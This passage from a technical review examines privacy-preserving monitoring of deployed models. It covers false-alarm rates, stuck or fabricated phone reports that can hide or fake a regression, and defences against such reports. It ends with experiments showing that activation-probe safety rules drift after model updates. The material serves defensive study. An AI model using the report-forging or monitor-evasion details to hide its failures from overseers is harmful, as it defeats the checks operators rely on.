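| Alarm threshold | 1,094.5 | 1,915 | 20.3 | 101.5 |
| Count after doubling | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of an alarm on day one | almost 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.004 |

Under local privacy, an alarm goes off only when the estimate for the segment reaches ten times the normal count. The estimate is negative on more than a third of normal days.

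The normal approximation is inaccurate for the segment under central privacy. A count that averages 10 is skewed toward high values, and Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. The exact false-alarm probability is 0.0032, more than twice the intended 0.00135, while the chance of detection is almost the same at 0.46. An operator who divides the fleet into 100 such segments and checks each one daily should expect about 117 false alarms a year, not the 49 that the approximation predicts. The approximation is better under local privacy, where about 274 of the 1,000 phones send a 1.

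Segments do not divide the privacy budget, because each phone belongs to only one of them. Metrics do divide it.

### Twenty metrics for a year

Suppose the operator checks 20 metrics of this kind every day, which is 20 × 365 = 7,300 checks a year. With the alarm threshold at three standard deviations, the operator can expect 7,300 × 0.00135, or about 10, false alarms a year. The expected number is the same if the metrics move together, but the alarms then come in clusters.

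To average one false alarm a year, the operator needs a false-alarm probability of 1/7,300 per check, which puts the threshold at 3.64 standard deviations. Under central privacy, the operator will still almost certainly detect the doubling. Under local privacy, the threshold rises to 2,110, above the average estimate after the doubling, and the chance of detecting it on a given day falls from 0.61 to 0.36.

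*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms in simulated 30-day periods without drift, using census data and no privacy noise. A popular index that compares histograms, with its usual fixed threshold of 0.2, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day and on 1.6 days with 200. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the index for ten bins averages about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 records, just under the threshold. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability by the number of checks, substantially reduces false alarms. This experiment does not support that conclusion, because the reported counts are identical with and without the correction.

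The detection figures so far assume ε = 1 for each of the 20 metrics, a total of 20 per phone per day. If the metrics instead share a total of ε = 1, each gets 0.05, and under local privacy the standard deviation of each count grows to about 6,300 phones. The extra 1,000 blocked phones are too few to detect reliably against that much noise. With the alarm threshold at 3.64 standard deviations, the chance of an alarm is about 1 in 4,000 on a day with the regression and 1 in 7,300 on a day without it.

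As in the two-sample tests, assigning each phone to one metric at random works better than splitting ε among the metrics, but not well enough. Each metric then has 5,000 phones at ε = 1, and the chance of detecting the doubling on any given day is about 1 in 500.

Central monitoring still works after the split. The Laplace noise now has scale 20, which raises the standard deviation only to 42 phones. The normal approximation fails again because much of the variation comes from Laplace noise. A threshold of 3.64 standard deviations, or 154 phones above normal, would give nearly six false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 189 phones brings the expected number back to one, and the doubling is still far above it.

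### How many alarms are real

Suppose four regressions occur in a year, each doubling one metric. Over 7,300 checks, even a small false-alarm probability can produce more false alarms than true ones. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calls ignoring this effect the base rate fallacy, and gives the example of a rare disease for which most positive results are wrong even though the test is accurate.

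*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of alarms that are real:

share = π·D / (π·D + (1 − π)·f)

π is the share of checks made during a regression, D is the probability of detection and f is the probability of a false alarm. If only the first day of each regression counts, π = 4/7,300. Under central privacy with an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, D is almost 1 and f = 0.00135, so 29% of alarms are real.

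| Budget and threshold | False alarms a year | Share real, central | Share real, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 per metric, 3 deviations | 9.9 | 29% | 20% |
| ε = 1 per metric, 3.64 deviations | 1.0 | 80% | 59% |
| ε = 1 for all 20 metrics, one false alarm a year | 1.0 | 80% | 0.1% |

In practice, a regression lasts until somebody fixes it, so with ε = 1 per metric, local monitoring eventually catches all four. It takes an average of 1.6 days at the lower threshold and 2.8 days at the higher one. If each regression produces one alarm, the local shares rise to match the central ones. Under the split budget, the average wait is about 11 years, even though the regressions persist.

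When few alarms are real, people also respond to them differently. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day, stopped using them and went back to inspecting the data by intuition. They could not tell whether uninteresting alerts meant that little had happened that day or that the threshold was badly set.

### Setting the threshold by cost

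Neither three standard deviations nor one false alarm a year takes account of what the two kinds of error cost. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm and M the cost of leaving a regression in place for another day. There are about 1,825 ordinary checks for every regression. At the best threshold t, measured in standard deviations, a slight increase saves as much on false alarms as it loses on misses:

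1,825 · F · φ(t) = M · φ(t − d)

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution, and d is the size of the regression in standard deviations, 1,000/305 = 3.28 under local privacy with ε = 1 per metric. Solving for t, and ignoring the small change in standard deviation after the doubling, gives

t = d/2 + ln(1,825 · F/M) / d

| Cost of a missed day (M/F) | Best threshold | False alarms a year | Chance of detection on day one |
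|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 4.6 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 42 | 0.77 |

A threshold of three standard deviations is best if a missed day is about 21 times as bad as an investigation, and 3.64 is best if it is about 2.6 times as bad. The formula counts only the first day of a regression. If the regression can also be missed on later days, the best threshold is somewhat lower. The formula also assumes that engineers investigate the forty-second false alarm as carefully as the first, which the public-health reviewers did not do.

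At some thresholds, monitoring is worse than no monitoring. At three standard deviations, local monitoring saves about 2.4 regression-days a year through first-day detections and causes 9.9 needless investigations. Counting only those days, it is worthwhile only if M is more than four times F. *RESCUE* (2026) finds a similar loss with a monitor that stops and resets a robot that has made no progress for a while. For one robot model, the resets are worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. For another, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

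Under central privacy, any threshold between 200 and 800 phones above normal makes both false alarms and missed regressions negligible for a doubling, so how harmful each error is hardly matters to the choice of threshold. It does matter for smaller changes, such as a rise from 1% to 1.1%. That rise adds 100 phones, or 3.2 standard deviations, which makes it about as hard to detect as a doubling under local privacy.

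### Pooling several days

When the operator adds up k days of reports, the signal of a lasting regression grows by a factor of k, but the standard deviation grows by only √k. Suppose the operator checks the total of the latest three local counts every day against a threshold of 3.64 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm is only 0.04 on the first day of the regression, because two of the three counts are still normal. It rises to 0.56 on the second day and 0.98 on the third. Checking each day separately gives a 0.36 chance of an alarm on the first day, but only a 0.74 chance of at least one alarm by the third. Pooling therefore detects some regressions later but leaves fewer undetected after three days. CUSUM and its private version, DP-CUSUM, do not require a fixed window.

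For the segment of 1,000 phones under central privacy, pooling a week of counts raises the chance of detection to more than 99%. Under local privacy, the same segment would need about 225 days to reach a 90% chance. That is roughly 225,000 reports, which a fleet of 225,000 phones could send in one day.

The effect on the privacy budget depends on the privacy unit. If the unit is one upload, adding up daily totals that the operator has already released uses no more of the budget, but computing a new three-day total from the raw uploads would be another release. In Google's system, as Cheu and colleagues describe it, the policy attached to each upload also limits how many results it may contribute to, and the key service keeps the record used to enforce this limit.

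If the unit of privacy is a person, three daily reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 3. Giving each report ε = 1/3 keeps the total at 1, but the extra noise reduces the chance of detecting a regression with the three-day total to about 0.04, which is lower than with a single report at ε = 1.

Phones can instead pool the days themselves, before adding any noise. Every three days, each phone sends one randomised bit at ε = 1 to report whether the rule fired on any of those days. If firings are independent from day to day, the share of phones whose true answer is "yes" rises from 2.97% to 5.88% when the daily rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the server almost certainly detects the change. But if the rule fires on the same phones every day, the share rises only from 1% to 2%, and the chance of detection is again 0.36. Even in the favourable case, the operator may have to wait three days after the update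 for a full window.

### Stuck and fabricated reports

So far every phone has reported correctly. Now suppose the update that doubles the block rate also breaks the reporting code on some phones, so they always send "no".

Under local privacy, the doubling adds only 1,000 × 0.462 = 462 "yes" reports to the 27,356 that the server normally receives. Each stuck phone removes 0.278 "yes" reports on average, nearly all of which would have been noise, so 462/0.278 = 1,661 stuck phones, or 1.7% of the fleet, are enough to cancel the doubling. Under central privacy, a stuck phone removes only its 2% chance of a true "yes", so half the fleet would have to get stuck to cancel it.

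Even a smaller fault, with 500 stuck phones, lowers the chance of local detection at three standard deviations from 0.61 to 0.24. The fault is dangerous when one update both changes the rule and breaks the reporting. If the same phones had been stuck for months, their silence would already be part of the normal rate and would hide almost nothing.

It takes about 640 phones stuck at "yes" to imitate a regression under local privacy and 1,010 under central privacy, so the two privacy models differ much less in this direction.

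Attackers can do the same damage on purpose by fabricating reports. According to Zhao and colleagues, they can send these from fake accounts bought cheaply in underground markets or from real accounts they have taken over. Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that the weakness is general in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019). An attacker who controls m of n devices can always shift a share by about m/n by lying about their inputs. In any local method where each device reports once without seeing other replies, the attacker can shift it by about m/(εn) by forging the noisy messages. This is because a private message barely depends on the data behind it, so the server has to magnify small differences between messages, and it magnifies forgeries equally. At ε = 0.1, about 105 stuck phones out of 100,000 would cancel the doubling.

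Histograms are more vulnerable to manipulation. With k bins, the best local methods limit the total shift across bins to roughly m·√k/(εn), but sending one randomised bit for every bin allows about m·k/(εn). The locally private two-sample test sends its one-hot reports this way. With ten bins, this gives an attacker about three times as much influence as the best methods, which use public randomness to reduce each report to a single bit.

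The way phones add noise also affects how large a number a fake phone can plausibly send. For a value between −1 and 1 at ε = 1, a method with only two possible outputs always reports −2.16 or 2.16, and another common method reports values between −4.08 and 4.08. Laplace noise has no limit, so one fake phone could send an enormous number that an honest phone could, in principle, also send.

### Defences and what they miss

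A range check rejects reports that no correct phone could send. When servers hold only encrypted or divided reports, they need a cryptographic version. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, specify one for a system called Prio3:

1. The phone splits its value into random-looking shares that add up to the value, and sends one share to each server along with pieces of a proof that the value is in range.
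2. The servers check the proof together, without reconstructing the value, and discard the report if the check fails.
3. Each server adds up its shares of the remaining reports, and combining these sums gives the total.

A false report can still pass the check if its value is valid. Geoghegan (2026) illustrates this in the draft of DAP, an internet standard for running such systems, with a survey of people's heights. A range check from 80 to 250 cm rejects a claim of 400 cm but accepts any number of false claims of 250 cm. For the safety rule, the check ensures that a fake phone counts as at most one blocked phone, but it accepts reports from a phone stuck on "no".

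The larger benefit comes from moving the noise off the phone. In DAP, the servers can add noise to the totals, so an attacker has no noisy message to forge and can only lie about the input. However, the user must trust at least one server to keep its shares private and add its noise.

Shuffling does not give this protection automatically. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some shuffled protocols a single attacker can send about as many false bits as there are users, because nobody can trace the messages. Its defence arranges users in a tree and counts every branch separately. If a branch's total differs too much from the sum of its parts, the server discards the total and uses the parts. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) uses trusted processors instead,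 so an attacker can only lie about inputs.

Device attestation helps guard against fake phones. In Apple's version, App Attest, an app creates a cryptographic key on the device and obtains a certificate that the key is valid. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains how the operator's server checks the certificate and later uses the key to verify messages from the app. According to Apple, the service verifies that the hardware is genuine and detects modified apps, but some types of app extension can't use it. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes an approximate count of attestations per device, which can reveal one phone serving many compromised copies of an app, but warns that no method detects fraud with certainty.

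Under local privacy, attestation is useful only if it covers the code that adds the noise. It also tends to identify the phone, so DAP suggests anonymous tokens or a separate proxy that authenticates phones and hides their addresses from the servers. Attestation does not help with the stuck phones in the example, because they are genuine devices running the operator's own faulty software.

Robust estimators, such as the median or a trimmed mean that discards the most extreme reports, limit the influence of a minority of bad values, but they work badly for rare events. The median of the true bits is 0 both before and after the doubling, and a mean that discards the highest 2% of reports is about 0 both times. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies these estimators for training models across many machines.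 It proves that clipping at a fixed bound beforehand breaks the estimators' guarantee, and that a bound based on the data preserves it. To tolerate 1,000 bad phones in the example, the paper's rule would reduce the 1,980 largest reports to the size of the next largest, which on a normal day would turn all 1,000 true "yes" reports into "no".

Under local privacy, robust estimators have a more basic problem, because a forged bit looks exactly like a genuine one. Cheu, Smith and Ullman show that no estimator can remove the extra influence of forged messages. Zhao and colleagues' bias-corrected clipping reduces that influence but does not identify fake phones.

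Simple faults are easier to find than attacks because their reports lack the recognisable pattern of honest noise. If all 1,661 stuck phones are the same phone model, that group sends zero "yes" reports on a day when the same number of honest phones would send about 460. If the server can link a phone's reports over time and phones draw fresh noise each day, it can also look for phones that always send "no", since only about 7 of 100,000 honest phones would do so for 30 normal days in a row. An attacker can evade both checks by mixing in some "yes" reports.

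## Experiments with drift detectors on devices

Experiments with drift detectors for phones and sensors mostly test whether a detector can detect a change when its reports contain no privacy noise. Researchers usually create the drift themselves by altering images or transactions, so they know when it starts. Adding noise to the same reports would only make the drift harder to detect.

### Pooling unreliable verdicts from many phones

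*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for monitoring models on phones without labelled data. If the model's confidence in a prediction is below 0.9, the phone flags the input as drifted. It sends this result to a server along with the time, its location, its device ID and the model version. By default it also uploads 1% of its inputs, which the server uses to adapt the model.

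Hao and colleagues tested the threshold on animal photographs, half of them clean and half altered with one of 16 effects such as blur, fog and snow. They scored it by F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The best score was 0.73, at thresholds around 0.9. This is modest, because flagging every image would score 0.67. A detector that caught 80% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 39% of the clean ones would also score 0.73.

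The alternative was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the confidence scores in a batch with those from the training data and produces one result for the whole batch. It did slightly better than the threshold with batches of more than four images, and worse with smaller ones. Hao and colleagues still chose the threshold, because it was unclear how long a phone should wait to fill a batch. In their simulated wildlife app, a phone takes two pictures a day on average, so a batch of five would take two and a half days to fill.

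Since single verdicts are unreliable, the server looks for conditions under which flags cluster. In one worked example, phones flag both pictures taken in snow and one of three taken in clear weather. The flagged share is 100% in snow and 33% otherwise, a ratio of 3, so snow ranks first as a possible cause. New York also looks suspicious because two of its three pictures are flagged. After the server removes the flags that snow explains, only one of the three is still flagged, so the server drops New York as a possible cause.

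In simulations of eight weather scenarios, this method grouped the pictures by cause perfectly in all but one, snow alone, where it scored 0.87 out of 1. Knowing the cause helps with repair. When the researchers supplied the true causes, adapting a separate model to each one raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.5%, while adapting a single model to all the data raised it to only 42.4%. The phones were simulated, and the rain, snow and fog were artificial effects timed to match historical weather.

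The method also works only for causes that affect most inputs. By default, the server accepts a condition as a cause only if phones flag at least 51% of the inputs recorded under it. A fault that raised the flagged share from 1% to 2% on one phone model would not meet this threshold, however many phones reported it.

Hao and colleagues leave better privacy protection to future work. Each verdict is a single yes-or-no bit, so phones could send it by randomised response. With one verdict from each of the 16 simulated phones in a city, the noise at ε = 1 would give the estimated share of yes verdicts a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, enough to hide many local causes. With 10,000 phones, the standard deviation would fall to about 1 point. The server would still see each phone's location and identity, and the uploaded images would have no protection.

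### Merging summaries of payments

For fraud models, Karayanni, Shahla and Hsiao (2024), in *Distributed Monitoring for Data Distribution Shifts in Edge-ML Fraud Detection*, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic without collecting every payment:

1. Each phone adds its payments to a t-digest, a compressed summary that stores a list of central values and how many payments each one represents.
2. After a set number of payments, the phone sends the digest to the server, with details such as the payer's location and age.
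3. The server merges the digest into a larger one for each population that it monitors.
4. When a merged digest covers enough payments, the server computes its largest gap from the training data and starts a new digest.

The main experiment used 284,807 real credit-card payments from 2013. Karayanni and colleagues drew 100,000 at random as the reference and another 100,000 as the new data, then raised some amounts to create shifts of different sizes. They ran the test 15 times for each size of shift. The median difference between the merged statistic and the exact one stayed below 0.004, and below 0.002 when there was a shift.

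These tests measured the error in the statistic but did not count false positives or false negatives. Karayanni and colleagues infer that both will be rare, because they treat a statistic above 0.03 to 0.05 as a sign of real change, and the largest error they measured for statistics near zero was below 0.006. If errors never exceed 0.006, compression can change the result at a threshold of 0.03 only when the exact statistic is between 0.024 and 0.036. The inference fails for an operator who uses a textbook critical value, which is about 0.006 for two samples of 100,000 and a 5% false-alarm rate, because compression error alone could account for most of that value.

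A digest is smaller than the raw data but not necessarily private. If one of its values represents a single payment, it is the exact amount of that payment. Central differential privacy would add little error to a statistic computed from exact cumulative shares. If no phone contributes more than 100 of the 100,000 payments, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.0014, which is no larger than the compression error.

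### Detectors for small devices and federated clients

Industrial sensors often have too little memory to store batches of data. Luys and Verbeke, in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (2025), propose LSDD, a detector that stores only a few numbers for each class. A small neural network reduces each input to two coordinates. The detector flags an input if its coordinates are too far from the usual centre of its predicted class, and raises an alarm when the share of recent inputs it has flagged exceeds a limit.

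One experiment compared two drift detectors, LSDD and D3, on vibration data from a motor with three types of bearing. Switching the motor's speed between 10 and 30 revolutions per second created the drift. LSDD detected all three switches, after 2.7 samples on average, with no false detections and an average peak memory of 224 kB. D3, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, detected two of the three, after 8.5 samples on average. It missed the last switch because it was still collecting data for retraining after the previous one.

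This is weak evidence about false alarms. Luys and Verbeke tuned both detectors by running 300 trials on the same dataset to minimize false alarms, misses and delay. One of the two best settings raises an alarm when just one of the last ten inputs is flagged, which would be risky on noisier data. They also shuffled the data within each speed, which removes slow changes that could set off a false alarm. They ran the tests on a laptop rather than a small device.

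In *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead run the drift test on a server. The device receives images in batches of 64 and sends at least 15 from each, choosing those that look most anomalous. The server compares each batch with the previous one using a permutation test at the 5% level. Updating the device's model could cause extra false alarms, because the model selects which images to send and a new model can select different ones even if the camera's surroundings have not changed.

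In federated learning, devices or institutions (called clients) train a shared model by exchanging model updates rather than raw data. In *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025), each client compares its latest window of data with the previous one. It measures covariate shift from the model's internal representation of its inputs, and label shift from a histogram of its labels. The client sends both summaries and both shift scores to the server, which groups similar clients and gives each group a suitable model. Accuracy was 5.5 to 12.9 percentage points higher than with other federated methods. *Shift Happens* leaves out concept drift because detecting it typically requires labelled data or expert knowledge.

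*FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) tries to separate concept drift from other shifts. Each client calculates the model's average output for each correct label, and the server groups clients with similar averages. If a client's new averages place it in a different group, the system treats this as concept drift and discards the client's older data. The method raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on three image datasets. However, it requires correct labels on every client, and the averages describe inputs given their labels, P(X|Y), rather than P(Y|X). Covariate shift could therefore be mistaken for concept drift. For example, fog that blurs every photograph of a cat can change the average output for cats even though the correct label is the same.

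These results cannot be used to rank the detectors because the studies measure different things. Nazar's F1 score is based on individual images, the motor test result is based on three speed changes, and the federated studies mainly report accuracy after adaptation. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes the evaluation of drift detectors as poorly standardised and fragile.

### What "privacy-preserving" protects

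Some of these systems keep raw data on the device, others protect the data that trained the model, and a few add noise with a formal guarantee. In *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026) apply differential privacy when the server combines clients' model weights into a shared model, but not when it checks for drift. To detect drift, the server compares the weights from different clients to find a client whose data differ from the rest. The noise protects people from anyone who receives the shared model, but the server sees each client's weights without noise.

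| Work | What the server receives | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | A verdict and device details for each input, plus 1% of inputs | Most raw inputs stay on the phone |
| Karayanni and colleagues | Compressed summaries of payments, with user details | The server does not collect every payment |
| Luys and Verbeke | A window of data after an alarm | Detection runs on the device |
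| Marinova and colleagues | At least 15 of every 64 images | The device withholds images with low anomaly scores |
| Bhope and colleagues | Summaries of inputs and labels, with shift scores | Raw data stay with the client |
| Peng and Tang | Average model outputs for each label | Raw data stay with the client |
| Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García | Each client's model weights | Anonymised records, and differential privacy for the shared model |

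As with secure aggregation, exact summaries can still reveal individual records even if the raw data stay on the device.

Varshney and Torra (2024), in *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models*, use a different privacy standard called integral privacy. A model meets this standard if several training sets with no records in common would produce it, so an intruder cannot tell which of them it came from. To find such models, they train small neural networks on many separate samples, group the networks that have nearly the same weights, and average the networks in each of the largest groups. The averaged models then make predictions on new data. A change detector called ADWIN monitors the uncertainty of these predictions and raises an alarm when the recent average uncertainty differs from the earlier average. The method needs labels only after an alarm, for retraining.

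They compared this with differentially private models at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the number of alarms on three of their seven data streams for the larger of two network designs.

| Method | Forest cover | Sine (synthetic) | Insects, abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, no privacy | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| Uncertainty, no privacy | 32 | 28 | 17 |
| Integral privacy | 33 | 14 | 14 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 31 | 28 | 0 |
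| Differential privacy, ε = 0.5 | 31 | 21 | 0 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | 29 | 31 | 0 |

Varshney and Torra conclude that noise can prevent differentially private models from detecting drift. The insect results fit this, but the networks had already failed before drift detection began. Their accuracy was 16.7% at all three privacy levels, which is what random guessing gives with six classes. On the synthetic stream, the noisiest models raised the most alarms. The table lists the number of alarms, but not how many were correct or how late they came, so it doesn't show which method detects drift best.

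Both kinds of privacy in this comparison protect the records used to train the models but not the telemetry, since the detector reads the uncertainty of each new prediction directly. Zhang, Xie and Zhang added calibrated noise to the monitoring statistic itself in their test on household devices, but a single run with one attack is too little to give a false-alarm rate or a miss rate.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept drift

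*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, found only two that monitor concept drift. Concept drift is hard to monitor largely for mathematical reasons. For example, suppose a model receives inputs a and b equally often, and then the correct answer to a changes.

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests, before and after | 50% | 50% |
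| Model's answer, before and after | yes | no |
| Model's confidence, before and after | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Correct answer before | yes | no |
| Correct answer after | no | no |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but the phones send the same mixture of answers and confidence scores as before.

A general inequality, due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, makes this precise. For any alarm rule,

P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ 1 − TV

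where TV is the total variation distance between everything the server receives before the change and everything it receives after it. Here TV is zero, so the two error probabilities must add up to at least 1. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the change at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More phones do not help, and neither does a larger ε. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models that rank company shares. When only P(Y|X) changes, no combination of the model's uncertainty scores can beat chance.

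Labels remove this limit, but an error rate alone still does not identify concept drift. Suppose the model is always right about a and right about b 80% of the time. If b grows from 50% to 80% of requests, the error rate rises from 10% to 16%, although P(Y|X) has not changed. Now suppose requests are split evenly, and the model is at first always right about a and always wrong about b. If both correct answers then switch, the error rate stays at 50% despite the concept drift. Hinder and colleagues therefore consider detectors that watch only the model's errors unsuitable for monitoring drift in general.

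In the experiments in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), detectors that used only the inputs missed every pure concept change, while detectors that used the error rate raised alarms on streams with only covariate shift. Those alarms can still matter to an operator, since accuracy may have fallen, but they are a misleading guide to repair because retraining on pure covariate shift wastes labels and can make the model's confidence less reliable. Oda's own monitor, which distinguishes the two kinds of drift, made no mistakes in 40 runs on simple benchmark streams. With so few runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

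### Substitutes for labels

User corrections are the easiest substitute to collect, but their rate depends on both the model's errors and the users' behaviour. If an assistant gets 5% of answers wrong, and users correct 10% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, they correct 1.45% of all answers. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the correction rate rises to 1.9%. It rises to almost the same level, 1.95%, if the error rate stays at 5% but a redesigned edit button doubles the share of wrong answers that users correct.

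Privacy makes this small signal harder to detect. If 100,000 phones each report on one answer a day, the doubled error rate adds 450 corrections to the usual 1,450. At ε = 1, this increase is about 12 standard deviations under central privacy but only about 1.5 under local privacy. Users may also have no reason to report an error that suits them, such as a safety rule failing to block their harmful request.

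Delayed labels can be more accurate, but waiting for them delays the alarm. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of loan defaults, which a lender may learn about long after the model's prediction. The earliest labels can also be unrepresentative. A borrower can default in the third month, but the lender cannot confirm full repayment until the loan ends, so a default rate based only on settled loans is too high at first. The operator can reduce such biases by comparing groups of predictions after the same waiting time. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proposes using outcomes from part of the forecast period instead of waiting for all of it.

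Some predictions never receive a label. If a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Requests blocked by a safety rule also go unlabeled if nobody reviews them later.

A small labelled sample can measure accuracy directly. If the usual error rate is known to be 5%, about 220 labelled answers give a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, with a 5% false-alarm probability. If each phone sends only a randomised bit for "right" or "wrong" at ε = 1, about 3,400 are needed. Labels from typical users are hard to obtain. People who agree to review answers may ask different questions from everyone else, so their error rate may stay the same while other users' error rate rises.

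The operator can also keep a set of test questions and regularly update the correct answers. Testing the model on these questions requires no user data and would show, for example, if it still names the previous prime minister after an election. The test set covers only questions the operator thought to include, but private telemetry could show which categories of question have become more common and need more tests.

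When a small sample includes real inputs, the operator can use each label to check every candidate model, so the candidates do not need separate samples. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a limited number of labels to decide whether a change to a deployed model would improve it. Old labels become less useful as the data drift, so the operator still has to add newly labeled inputs regularly.

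Disagreement with a stronger model avoids human labelling. If the phone's model has error rate e₁, the stronger one has error rate e₂, and they disagree on a share D of inputs, then

D − e₂ ≤ e₁ ≤ D + e₂

With 8% disagreement and a 2% error rate for the stronger model, the phone's model is wrong on 6% to 10% of inputs. These bounds are useful only if the operator knows that the stronger model's error rate, e₂, is still small. If both models were trained before an election that changed the prime minister, they will keep agreeing on the wrong name. A stronger model with access to current information may catch this error, but it needs the user's request as input. If it runs on a server, either the raw input has to leave the phone or the server needs protected hardware of the kind Google uses for telemetry.

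### When label-free detection works

Some detectors find harmful drift without labels because the drift in their tests also changes the inputs. Tziouvaras and colleagues report drift-detection F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for a model that locates devices from radio signals, and 0.80 to 1.00 for one that detects faulty wireless links. These scores were up to 0.24 higher than the best classical detector's.

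One of the two detectors treats the deployed model's most confident predictions on new data as correct labels. It trains a second model for a few rounds on the original data, then continues training it on the new data with these assumed labels. If the second model's scores differ enough between the two stages, the detector recommends retraining.

This can work when new classes appear, such as locations that were absent from the training data. New locations bring different radio signals, so P(X) changes along with P(Y|X). The method also relies on the new signals disturbing the deployed model's confident predictions or making them harder for the second model to learn. Neither happens in the two-input example, because the deployed model would label a "yes" and b "no" both before and after the change, and the second model would learn the same task each time.

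*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) tests another kind of label-free warning, for models that analyse networks of connected items. The method tracks which parts of a network the model relies on and tries to raise an alarm before the model's reliability guarantee fails. Whether it can warn early depends on which parts of the network will change, and checking this requires labels and prior knowledge. The warning can therefore help an operator who already understands the likely fault, but it cannot show by itself that an unfamiliar system is safe to run without labels.

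Even when the inputs change, a model's outputs may give no warning. Şenol (2026) tested this in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, using 100-turn conversations in which language models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock. Each of three models had 30 conversations. The questions were of constant difficulty, and every turn had a known correct answer. When the models saw their full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns.

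Şenol applied five standard drift detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN, to measures of reply quality. A signal counted as an early warning only if it raised an alarm before accuracy did and kept its false-alarm rate under control, across models. None of the label-free signals met these criteria. Logical coherence fell much less than accuracy; a model that has lost track of the stock can still reason consistently from the wrong number. Repeated replies to the same question also became more alike.

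The result comes from conversations with older language models rather than a fleet of devices, and the measures that compare repeated replies were complete for only one model, GPT-4o-mini. The failure is also partly due to how little evidence one conversation provides. Even if the correct answers were available, a model with an accuracy of 0.6 would have an average over 20 turns with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a drop to 0.5 could easily be chance. Şenol found that a single 100-turn conversation was enough to detect only very large drops. Pooling reports from many phones would reduce this variation, but it would not make coherence a better measure of accuracy.

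## Experiments with safety rules after a model update

A model update is easier to check than a change in the outside world because the operator knows when it ships and can run the same prompts through the old and new models. Shire and Kim made this comparison for safety rules based on a model's internal activations. In their most extreme cases, an update made the rule flag fifteen times as many harmless prompts or half as many harmful ones, but a standard measure of classifier quality hardly changed in either case.

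### A frozen rule under 16 updates

The rule in these experiments is a probe, a simple linear classifier that gives each prompt a score. Each comparison had four steps:

1. Train the probe on the old model's activations for up to 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful.
2. Score a separate set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that at most 1% of them reach it.
3. Replace the old model with the new one, but keep the probe and the threshold.
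4. Run further harmless and harmful prompts through both models, and compare the shares that the rule flags.

A threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so chance affects it a lot. Shire and Kim therefore averaged their results over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts and five versions of the probe.

The experiments covered 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were also tested on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons. In the first nine comparisons, most of the updates turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The rule failed closed in eight of these nine, meaning it flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. The other nine comparisons cover new releases of assistants and later stages of training. In these, the rule failed closed twice and failed open (became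 too permissive) once.

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to assistant | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to assistant | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a later training stage | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
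| Mistral 7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose about 15 times, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits. The rule also caught more harmful prompts in all ten comparisons where it failed closed, so the users it hurt were those with harmless requests.

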